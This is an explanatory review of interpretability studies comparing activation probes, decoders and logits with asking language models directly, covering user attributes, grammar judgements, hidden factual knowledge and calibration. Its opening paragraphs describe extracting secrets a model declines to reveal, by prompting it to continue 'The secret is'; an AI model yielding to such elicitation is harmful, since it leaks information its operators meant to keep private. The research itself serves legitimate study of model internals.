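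A decoder trained only on questions about system prompts identified the user's gender 91 per cent of the time with the best learning rate, but 65 per cent with the second best. This difference is a problem for anyone who doesn't already know the answer, because they can't check which learning rate works.

The best method that used only text also extracted secrets, by having the model continue a user's message that began with something like "The secret is". A model that declines a direct question may therefore still give the answer when the request takes another form. The decoders, which read activations, matched or beat the text-only method on two of the three tests.

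### Accurate about the user, wrong about the model

A probe trained on true labels learns to predict who the user is, but the model's behaviour may depend on something else. Suppose a model has 50 male and 50 female users, and treats anyone who asks about engineering as a man. If 20 of the women ask about engineering, the model misclassifies only those 20.

Suppose the women's writing style differs from the men's, and the activations encode the style even though the model's advice doesn't depend on it. A probe trained on true genders could use the style to classify all 100 users correctly, but it would predict the model's behaviour for only 80 of them. A probe trained on revealed beliefs could predict the behaviour for all 100, but it would be wrong about the gender of 20.

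The decoder learned from examples selected to match the model's behaviour, so the labels may explain some of its advantage over the truth-trained probe at predicting revealed beliefs on PRISM. Choi and colleagues also trained probes on revealed beliefs, but they claim an advantage only over the probe trained on true genders. When they trained decoders on unfiltered data, reading accuracy stayed the same or fell. However, the filter also removes badly written examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

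### Steering through the decoder

If a decoder reads something the model uses, changing what it reads should change the model's behaviour. To test this, Choi and colleagues tried to change the model's beliefs about SelfDescribe users, for example from Swiss to Lebanese. GPT-5.1 wrote ten questions and answers consistent with the new country. The researchers then adjusted the recorded activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder give those answers, put the altered activations back into the subject model, and checked its replies.

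Transluce tried two main decoder designs, one that reads a single middle layer and one that reads every layer. The two predict users' attributes about equally well, and both switched their answers to the new value. The subject model's behaviour usually followed with the all-layer decoder, although more gradually. With the single-layer decoder, the model's behaviour changed much less.

One likely reason is that the adjustment is chosen to change the decoder's answer, and may not change the information the subject model relies on. The original information also remains in the layers the researchers didn't alter, where it can still affect later tokens. Altering every layer is a stronger intervention, so the test results depend on more than what the two decoders read.

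A third decoder read the "keys" and "values" at every layer, which are the numbers that carry information between tokens. It predicted attributes about as well as the others but failed to steer the model. Another decoder, trained on more general questions, was nearly perfect at reading SelfDescribe but worse at steering.

A second test changed the subject model without using the decoder. The researchers found small groups of neurons that influenced the model's belief that a user was from France (14 neurons), India (26) or South Korea (8), and strengthened their activity. The decoders' answers moved towards the chosen country along with the model's, and this time the single-layer decoder did as well as the all-layer one. The single-layer decoder can therefore detect a real change in the model's belief, even though it is not good at causing one.

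### Whether the decoder reads beliefs or text

A decoder is a language model, so it can make its own guesses about people. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn of "text inversion", in which a decoder reconstructs the text from the activations and bases its answer on the reconstruction. The decoder may then be right about the user without having read any of the subject model's beliefs. Garg raised a similar objection to the probes of Chen and colleagues by showing that a text classifier did about as well.

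Choi and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the text alone, so their reading scores don't rule out the possibility that the decoder inferred its answers from the text. The neuron test is better evidence because the decoder's answer changed with the model's behaviour while the text stayed the same.

Decoders also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues found that theirs often guessed wrong and answered even when it had little evidence. Bauer and colleagues found that some decoders answer "No" to almost any yes/no question. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one decoder's answers were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits had an AUC of 0.83. The decoder's logits contained information that its answers didn't, so the choice between reading logits and asking for an answer applies to decoders too.

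Bauer and colleagues reduced errors by asking repeatedly and keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed. A decoder that had to name a secret word was right 46.6 per cent of the time without this filter and 94.3 per cent of the time with it, but the filter kept only 19.4 per cent of cases.

Huang, Choi and colleagues tried to make decoders easier to check by compressing the activations at each token into 16 active concepts, chosen from about 33,000, and giving the decoder only those. Their decoder predicted gender and age, attributes it was not trained on, about as well as a decoder without this limit. A person can look up the concepts, but they aren't always informative. For one user whom the system prompt described as having "male-pattern genetic predispositions", the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

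### Using multiple-choice answers as the belief

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a model's belief by its multiple-choice answers, read from the logits in the same way, because written answers may contain refusals or hedges. It uses these answers as the target, whereas the Transluce study used them as one of the competing methods.

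One experiment tested how well probes carry over from explicit statements about a user to natural conversations, using 13 attributes and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on explicit statements had a macro F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations. A probe's near-perfect score on explicit statements is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do when users don't describe themselves.

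Those scores measure agreement with the model's multiple-choice answers, not with the truth or with the advice it gives. In the Transluce study, Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice answers often matched its behaviour, so they may be a reasonable substitute for it. The 70B model almost never picked the right gender, so a probe trained on its answers might only learn to predict how the model avoids the question.

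### Two small forum studies

Asking can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a study posted on an online forum, tested Llama-3.2-3B on 600 of Chen and colleagues' invented conversations. Probes identified the user's age group with up to 95 per cent accuracy. When the author asked the model to choose between child, adolescent, adult and older adult, it answered "child" for most users in every age group.

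The model defaulted to a wrong answer, "child", rather than refusing. "Child" was the first option in the question, so a preference for the first position could explain the default. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model had inferred the user's age, since the wording of these conversations gives it away.

Steering the activations towards the correct age group made the model's answers more accurate. The author interprets this as helping the model use what it already knows. But the author had to know the correct group to choose the direction, so the steering may instead have supplied the answer.

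The other study trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B to tell expert Python programmers from novices, using 400 prompts written by ChatGPT. In a comparison on 20 prompts, the probe was right every time, and asking the model gave the right answer 16 times. If both methods were tested on the same prompts, they disagreed only on the four that asking got wrong.

A sign test shows how surprising that would be if the methods were equally good. Each disagreement would then be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of all four going the same way is

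p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

A difference this one-sided would arise by chance in one comparison out of eight. The probe's perfect score was probably lucky too, because it was right only 88.3 per cent of the time on the full test set. At that rate, it would answer 20 in a row correctly about 8 per cent of the time. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would have required at least six disagreements, all in the probe's favour.

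## Judging grammar: sentence probabilities against asking

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar without asking it anything. They write two sentences that differ in one place, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", which linguists call a minimal pair. They then compare the total log-probability the model assigns to each sentence, and the model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence scores higher.

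Instead of comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, researchers can show it both and ask which is better. By 2023, some linguists were citing such answers as evidence that language models lack basic grammatical knowledge. Hu and Levy compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) and found that models often did worse when asked than when judged by their sentence probabilities.

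### Hu and Levy's four experiments

Hu and Levy used the model's output probabilities for both methods. In one, they compared the probabilities of the sentences themselves. In the other, they asked the model a question about the sentences and compared the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "1" and "2", instead of collecting written replies.

| Task | Direct measurement | Question |
|---|---|---|
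| Predict the last word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Which word is most likely to come next? |
| Choose the more plausible word | "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words is more likely? |
| Judge one sentence | Probability of each sentence in a minimal pair | Is this a good English sentence? (Yes or No) |
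| Compare two sentences | The same probabilities | Which is the better English sentence? (1 or 2) |

Hu and Levy worded each prompt in three ways: as a simple question, as an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and as a longer version that put more text between the sentence and the answer. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model from Google with up to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models, one from the GPT-3 generation and two from GPT-3.5. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for its chat models.

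Direct measurement was nearly always the best method or tied for best. The few exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted the last word best when given the instruction. For every model that did better than chance, asking about two sentences together worked better than asking about one at a time.

The researchers also correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation generally weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word, and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer.

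A small test in Mandarin gave a different result. GPT-3.5 chose correctly between two sentences about 60 per cent of the time by sentence probability and about 80 per cent when asked. Hu and Levy suggest that the model may score Chinese sentences poorly when no Chinese text comes before them, and the question included some.

They conclude only that a model's wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that it hasn't learned the rule. They don't claim that probabilities are always the better measure, and they recommend prompting for questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities.

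### What a question demands

To answer a question about grammar, a model has to understand the question, work out which sentence is better and connect that sentence to the right label. Scoring the sentences requires none of these steps. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could know the grammar as well as one that had, and still be unable to answer.

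Psychologists have the same problem with young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that the extra demands of a test, such as understanding the question, would hurt weaker models most. They compared models of different sizes and at different stages of training on word prediction and minimal pairs. The gap between asking and direct measurement was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

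Models asked to judge grammar often choose an answer by its position. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs, asking about each pair in both orders. Ten models favoured the same letter in both orders for more than 95 per cent of the pairs, so their written answers would be right only about half the time.

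The logits contained more information than those answers. Babarytskyi and colleagues averaged each model's preference across the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter. By this measure, Lapa 12B, a base model with extra training on Ukrainian text, was right on 75.8 per cent of the pairs, although it favoured the same letter in both orders almost every time. A model that ignored the sentences would score about 50 per cent after averaging, so Lapa's logits must have depended on their content, though the researchers don't treat such scores as evidence of grammatical knowledge.

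Only four models chose the same sentence in both orders for more than 60 per cent of the pairs. For three of them, the two methods were about equally accurate. The fourth, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, scored 76.6 per cent by sentence probability and 73.1 per cent when asked.

### Larger and newer models

Asking can be more accurate in larger models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models, some base and some post-trained, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Sentence probabilities were more accurate in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and asking was more accurate in the rest.

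However, the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model's answers were based on its own sentence probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. Song and colleagues found no better match. The answers seem to draw on knowledge that is partly separate from what the model uses to write sentences.

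In a more recent comparison, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tests 17 post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on which word to emphasise in a sentence. For example, when "Phil gave a book to the senator" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", the stress should fall on "senator", not "book". Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

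Sentence probabilities did better than chance in every model and better than asking in the smaller ones. But in three of the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which of the two sentences was better gave much more accurate results. The largest, with 31 billion parameters, answered correctly up to 95.3 per cent of the time. Asking about one sentence at a time worked less well, as in Hu and Levy's study.

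Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word unless the conversation already contains emphasis. Without it, both sentences are unlikely, so comparing their probabilities becomes less reliable. When the sentences are part of a question, it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to write them.

To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but generally less when the model could compare the two sentences. Asking was significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. Hu and Levy's warning therefore also applies in reverse, since a model can give the worse sentence a higher probability and still recognise the better one when asked.

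Results also depend on what the test is about. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Probability versus Prompting*, found that reading probabilities worked clearly better than asking on rules of politeness in Hindi and Korean. Larger models that they could only ask did no better than smaller ones whose probabilities they could read. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking generally did better on scalar inferences, such as understanding "some" to mean "not all".

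Post-training may also make the sentence probabilities less accurate, as it did in five of the six pairs of base and post-trained models in the Ukrainian study.

Hu and Levy's result has therefore held up mainly for smaller models. Researchers have tested it on recent post-trained models with up to 35 billion parameters and on older ones with up to 405 billion. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading commercial models because they can't get the probability of a sentence they choose.

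### Why an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable

The probability of a sentence depends on what it says as well as on whether it is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues separate the two with a simple model of how people write. Let P(m) be the probability that someone wants to express the message m, ε the small chance that they make a grammatical error, and K the number of errors they could make. The probabilities of the correct sentence s and of a version s′ with one particular error are then roughly

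P(s) ≈ P(m) · (1 − ε)

P(s′) ≈ P(m) · (1 − ε) · ε / K

The message affects the probability of both sentences equally, so it cancels when we compare them. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the incorrect one, however unusual the message.

When two sentences aren't a matched pair, a difference in what they say can affect their probabilities more than a difference in grammar. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but it may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because "he" is a much more common subject than "Cordelia". The early model GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge" because people rarely write about several moons. No single probability cut-off can therefore reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

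Even a minimal pair can mislead if people often make the "error". Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name when you address someone, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". On average, the 19 models in the Ukrainian study gave the required form a higher probability in only 15.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 95.1 per cent for subject–verb agreement. Correcting for sentence length raised the average to 32.3 per cent. Extra training on Ukrainian text also raised the score of the model that became Lapa 12B, from 26.7 to 56.0 per cent.

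The same study included expressions borrowed from Russian that Ukrainian style guides reject. The models did worst on the ones that Ukrainian speakers commonly use. Their probabilities for these expressions were a poor guide to the official rules, though they probably reflected how people write.

### Probing for grammar

Sentence probabilities reflect more than grammar, so two studies in 2026 looked for a separate signal of grammaticality in the models' activations. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes on six open base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They copied 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged the copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probes learned to tell the originals from the damaged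 copies using the activations at the last token.

The researchers chose the best layer for each model using sentences they had held back from training. But damaged sentences are easy to detect. When they trained probes on BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs, those probes separated damaged sentences from originals with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. The harder test for the main probes was whether they would work on sentences written by linguists, with errors unlike those in training. The ranges below cover all six models and include the 95 per cent confidence intervals:

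| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within a pair (accuracy) | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, single sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, single sentences (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probes were also more accurate than asking the models, although base models are not trained to answer questions. Their advantage over sentence probabilities varied with the kind of grammar tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe judged more pairs correctly for words such as "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context (80 per cent against 68), but fewer for sentences that leave out repeated words (78 per cent against 86).

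Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested whether the probes were detecting plausibility instead of grammar, using pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Both sentences are grammatical, and sentence probabilities identified the plausible one more accurately than the probes did. The study has no text-only baseline, but a classifier that had learned to spot random insertions from the wording would find few useful cues in a pair that differs only in "has" and "have".

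Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. In the four models tested, they matched or beat sentence probabilities at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in all six languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe raised the AUC over sentence probabilities from 0.66 to 0.83 in Swedish and from 0.59 to 0.70 in Japanese. But sentence probabilities were more accurate in all four models at choosing the grammatical sentence in a Dutch minimal pair.

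A simpler probe did less well in small models. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as the probe's direction. They tested 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters and always read the last layer. On BLiMP pairs, the probe ranged from 13.4 points below sentence probability to 6.9 points above it, and generally did better in larger models. Some of the advantage in the other study may therefore come from its more flexible probes and choice of layer.

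Li and Kim also tested whether their probe was only measuring probability. They trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. Average accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about grammar separate from sentence probability. Neither study altered the activations to see whether the models use that information when generating text.

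## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not say

Probes can find information about grammar that sentence probabilities miss, and the same may be true of facts. A model may answer a question wrongly even when a classifier could pick out the right answer from the model's activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. In their experiments, a linear probe ranked answers more accurately than three scores based on the logits, so reading the logits did not recover all the information missing from the written answers.

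### Ranking many answers instead of marking one

A single reply is a poor test of what a model knows, because another run or another wording may produce a different answer. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many plausible answers to a question, give each one a score, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

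K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. K depends on the scoring method, so one model can have several values for the same question.

Three external scores use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of the whole answer, and the second corrects that probability for length. The third, which many papers call P(True), comes from likelihood-based probing, which here means asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and the proposed answer.

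Here are Gemma-2-9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
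| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. "Volvo" is more probable than three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" is more probable than none, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. Correcting for length lowers it to 0.25. P(True) gives 0.625, because "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" and a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks every pair correctly, but it gives all six answers probabilities below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject them all.

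A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K (internal) > highest average K (any external score) + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences. In the study, the difference had to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The definition covers every possible external score, but an experiment can only try some of them. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the models to write out a score for each answer, and dropped this after it did badly in early tests. A better question could still narrow the gap.

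### How the study worked

The study tested post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions of four types: whom a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. It used these types because their answers are hard to guess and easy to mark.

For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. For 64 per cent of the questions, the model hadn't produced the reference answer in its exact form, so they added it. They dropped the questions where every sampled answer was correct, about 8 per cent, because those had no wrong answers to compare with the correct ones.

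Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and found that 91 to 100 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the type of question. Requiring an exact match would have missed 60 to 81 per cent of the correct answers, such as those that used a different form of a name.

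The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, 500 of each type, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and raised the temperature to 2 to get a wrong answer to the same question. If they had just collected the model's right and wrong answers, most right answers would have come from questions familiar to the model and most wrong ones from unfamiliar questions. The probe could then have learned to detect familiar questions instead of correct answers.

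The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and question type. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, but the difference ranged from 57 per cent for Gemma to only 14 per cent for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 per cent.

P(True) was the best external score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The models were therefore better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Asking Llama whether each candidate was correct recovered most of the knowledge that the probe did.

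### Right answers that never appear

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one, though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95 per cent of the time, so the models were extremely unlikely to give these answers. The share falls to 7.2 per cent when the count includes only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1 per cent.

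Some of these cases could be luck. With four incorrect answers, a random ranking would put the reference answer first one time in five. But there were usually far more incorrect answers than that. For the marriage questions, the judge rejected about 311,000 answers across the three models, or roughly 200 per question, so the reference answer is unlikely to rank first by chance.

If the probe can recognise the right answer, it should also help to choose among the samples. These are the shares of questions answered correctly with each method, averaged over the three models:

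| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added to the list | 32.0% |
| Any correct answer among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12 per cent. Adding the reference answer would raise the gain to 52 per cent, but this requires already having the answer. A correct answer was available for 44.3 per cent of the questions, and the probe picked a correct one for only about half of those questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples were guesses that the model could not distinguish from wrong answers.

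Models with more hidden knowledge did not necessarily improve more. Gemma had the largest gap in K but improved by only 1 point, while Llama had the smallest gap and improved by 3.3 points. A correct answer can score higher than most of the incorrect ones, which raises K, and still not be chosen because one incorrect answer scores higher.

### Whether the probe learned the answers itself

A probe could learn the tested facts from its own training data, so Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from that data. For marriages, they also made sure that no one asked about in training was an answer in the test, and that no one asked about in the test was an answer in training. Otherwise, a probe trained on whom Ann married could also answer whom her husband married. With these overlaps removed, 2,000 training questions are very unlikely to have taught the probe who wrote the books in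 the test.

The probe was trained on all four types of question, but recognising the type doesn't help it rank answers. Every candidate for the Volvo question comes with the same question, so the probe has to use differences between the answers. K is therefore a stricter test than the usual one, which mixes answers to different questions and so lets a probe raise its score by identifying the easy questions.

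The probe must have learned more than how probable each answer was, because it gave first place to answers that the model almost never produces. Probability would have been an excellent clue in training, where the correct answer was always the greedy one and the incorrect answer came from high-temperature sampling.

One company makes many products and one record label represents many musicians, so the probe could have learned from its training labels that certain names are often correct. The filters the researchers describe don't remove these repeated answers. A text-only baseline would show how much they helped the probe, but the study doesn't include one. The probe also did better on the marriage questions, where repeated names are a less likely explanation because an answer rarely fits more than one question.

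The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled examples, while the external scores used none. As with any probe, its success doesn't show that the model could have used the information to answer.

### When the verdict is already in the logits

Many other claims that models know more than they say are based on comparing a probe with the model's written answers, without considering the logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), most of the difference between the probe and the written answers disappears once the comparison includes the logits.

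One experiment tested whether small open models could tell if a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest had one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. But the difference between its "YES" and "NO" logits separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without training a probe. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument it had not seen in training, had an AUC of 0.964.

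The model was so biased toward "YES" that the "YES" logit was higher for every conclusion, but the margin was larger for the valid ones. Moving the threshold for that margin raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it removed the bias.

| Model | Written answers, accuracy | Logits, AUC | Probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
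| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Reading its logits with an adjusted threshold gave 94.2 per cent. The probe's remaining advantage at this size was less than 0.01.

Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded, since a probe given the conclusion without the premises still had an AUC of 0.817. For conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, that probe's AUC fell to 0.592, while the ordinary probe scored 0.915. So the model's activations also reflected whether the premises supported the conclusion.

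Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge results from a badly placed threshold. This can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because a constant bias towards calling answers correct leaves the order of the candidates, and therefore K, unchanged. The tasks also differ, since Villuri's logic problems contained everything the model needed, while Gekhman's questions about books and marriages required it to recall a fact.

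In another test in the logic study, the models wrote their own conclusions. A classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, reached an AUC of 0.947 at predicting whether a 4B model's conclusion was correct, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without looking at activations.

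### Predicting success from the question alone

A probe can also be trained to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and took the difference between the average activations for the questions it got right and those it got wrong. This difference defines a direction, and a new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

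They used trivia questions to find the direction and then applied it to other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model for a percentage chance that it would answer correctly. They also trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, which serves as a text-only floor. These are the lowest and highest AUCs among the six models:

| Questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
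|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.78–0.86 |
| School maths problems | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier beat the probe in five of the six models, so the probe's accuracy there is not evidence that the activations add information beyond the text. The results on new subjects are evidence of this, because the probe beat both alternatives for birth years and cities in every model, often with a large lead over the text classifier.

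None of the methods worked well on the school maths problems, which take several steps. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, stated confidence predicted success at simple arithmetic better than the probe did, with an AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.835.

For one model, the correct birth years with the highest probe scores included those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored near the bottom. The probe's direction may therefore measure how familiar a subject is. Such a measure would help predict success, but familiarity depends largely on the question and would probably be similar for another model trained on similar text.

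#### Using another model's activations

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain private information about its own success. They trained probes on a different model's activations to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. If the first model's activations do contain private information, a probe trained on them should predict better than one trained on the other model's activations.

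On complete test sets, the three models tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the maths problems, so a sign that one model would fail was also a good sign that another would.

The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, without retraining the probes. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5 per cent, which was significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage on maths problems. The models do seem to have some private information about which facts they can recall, but much less than the overall accuracy of such probes suggests.

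#### Recall is not truth

A model can recall something about a subject and still answer incorrectly. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistakes based on a learned association, such as naming the city where a writer lived instead of the one where the writer was born, from mistakes without such a basis. The model's activations for the first kind largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard methods fail to detect these mistakes. The other mistakes form a distinct group that is easy to detect. A probe may therefore work well on obscure subjects but miss the errors that sound most convincing.

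#### Predicting what the model will do

Predicting the model's answer is easier than predicting whether that answer is right. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* used probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the prompt to predict the answer the model would give after writing out its reasoning. The probes' predictions were used only when their confidence was high enough for about 90 per cent of them to match the model's answer. Otherwise, the model wrote out its reasoning and answered as usual. On 27 text classification datasets, this cut the computation needed to generate answers by an average of 65 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on average, and the largest loss was 1.34 percentage points.

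The probes made confident predictions about whether the model would refuse a harmful request in more than 83 per cent of cases. They did so about whether it would decline to answer an unanswerable question in 15 per cent of cases on one dataset and 44 per cent on another, and about whether it would express low confidence in its answer in typically around 4 per cent. The probes also did worse when the model went on to write a longer reply.

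They failed to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, because this depends on facts that the model may lack. That seems to conflict with the results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, but that team deliberately avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess counts as a success. They also measured only how well the probe ranked questions. An AUC of 0.8 is far better than chance, but it may leave few questions whose outcome a probe can predict with 90 per cent confidence.

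### Stated confidence against token probability

Someone without access to a model's activations can ask how confident it is or use the probability of its answer. In 2023, asking looked better for models trained as assistants. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two in ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and Llama-2-70B-Chat. These are GPT-4's calibration errors on trivia, science questions, and questions designed to attract common misconceptions:

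| Method | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, estimated from samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with stated probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses probably helped because it made the model consider alternatives before rating its top guess. Letting it reason first did not improve calibration. When Claude 1 gave a single guess, its stated confidence was less well calibrated than its sampled probabilities on two of the three datasets.

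The companies didn't provide logits for most of the models in this study, so Tian and colleagues estimated probabilities by taking ten samples and using the share of the most common answer. This tends to overstate confidence. If a model had ten equally likely answers, at least one would almost always appear twice or more, giving an estimate of at least 20 per cent instead of 10. Taking 20 samples from ChatGPT didn't improve its calibration much, though, so the small samples probably don't explain the whole difference.

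#### Where the probability comes from

Later comparisons disagree. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found one reason, which is that the same answer can get a different probability depending on the text before it. They tested each of five open models on four datasets. Each model gave an answer and a stated probability together. Kim and Kang kept both fixed and measured the answer's token probability, corrected for length, at different places in the text.

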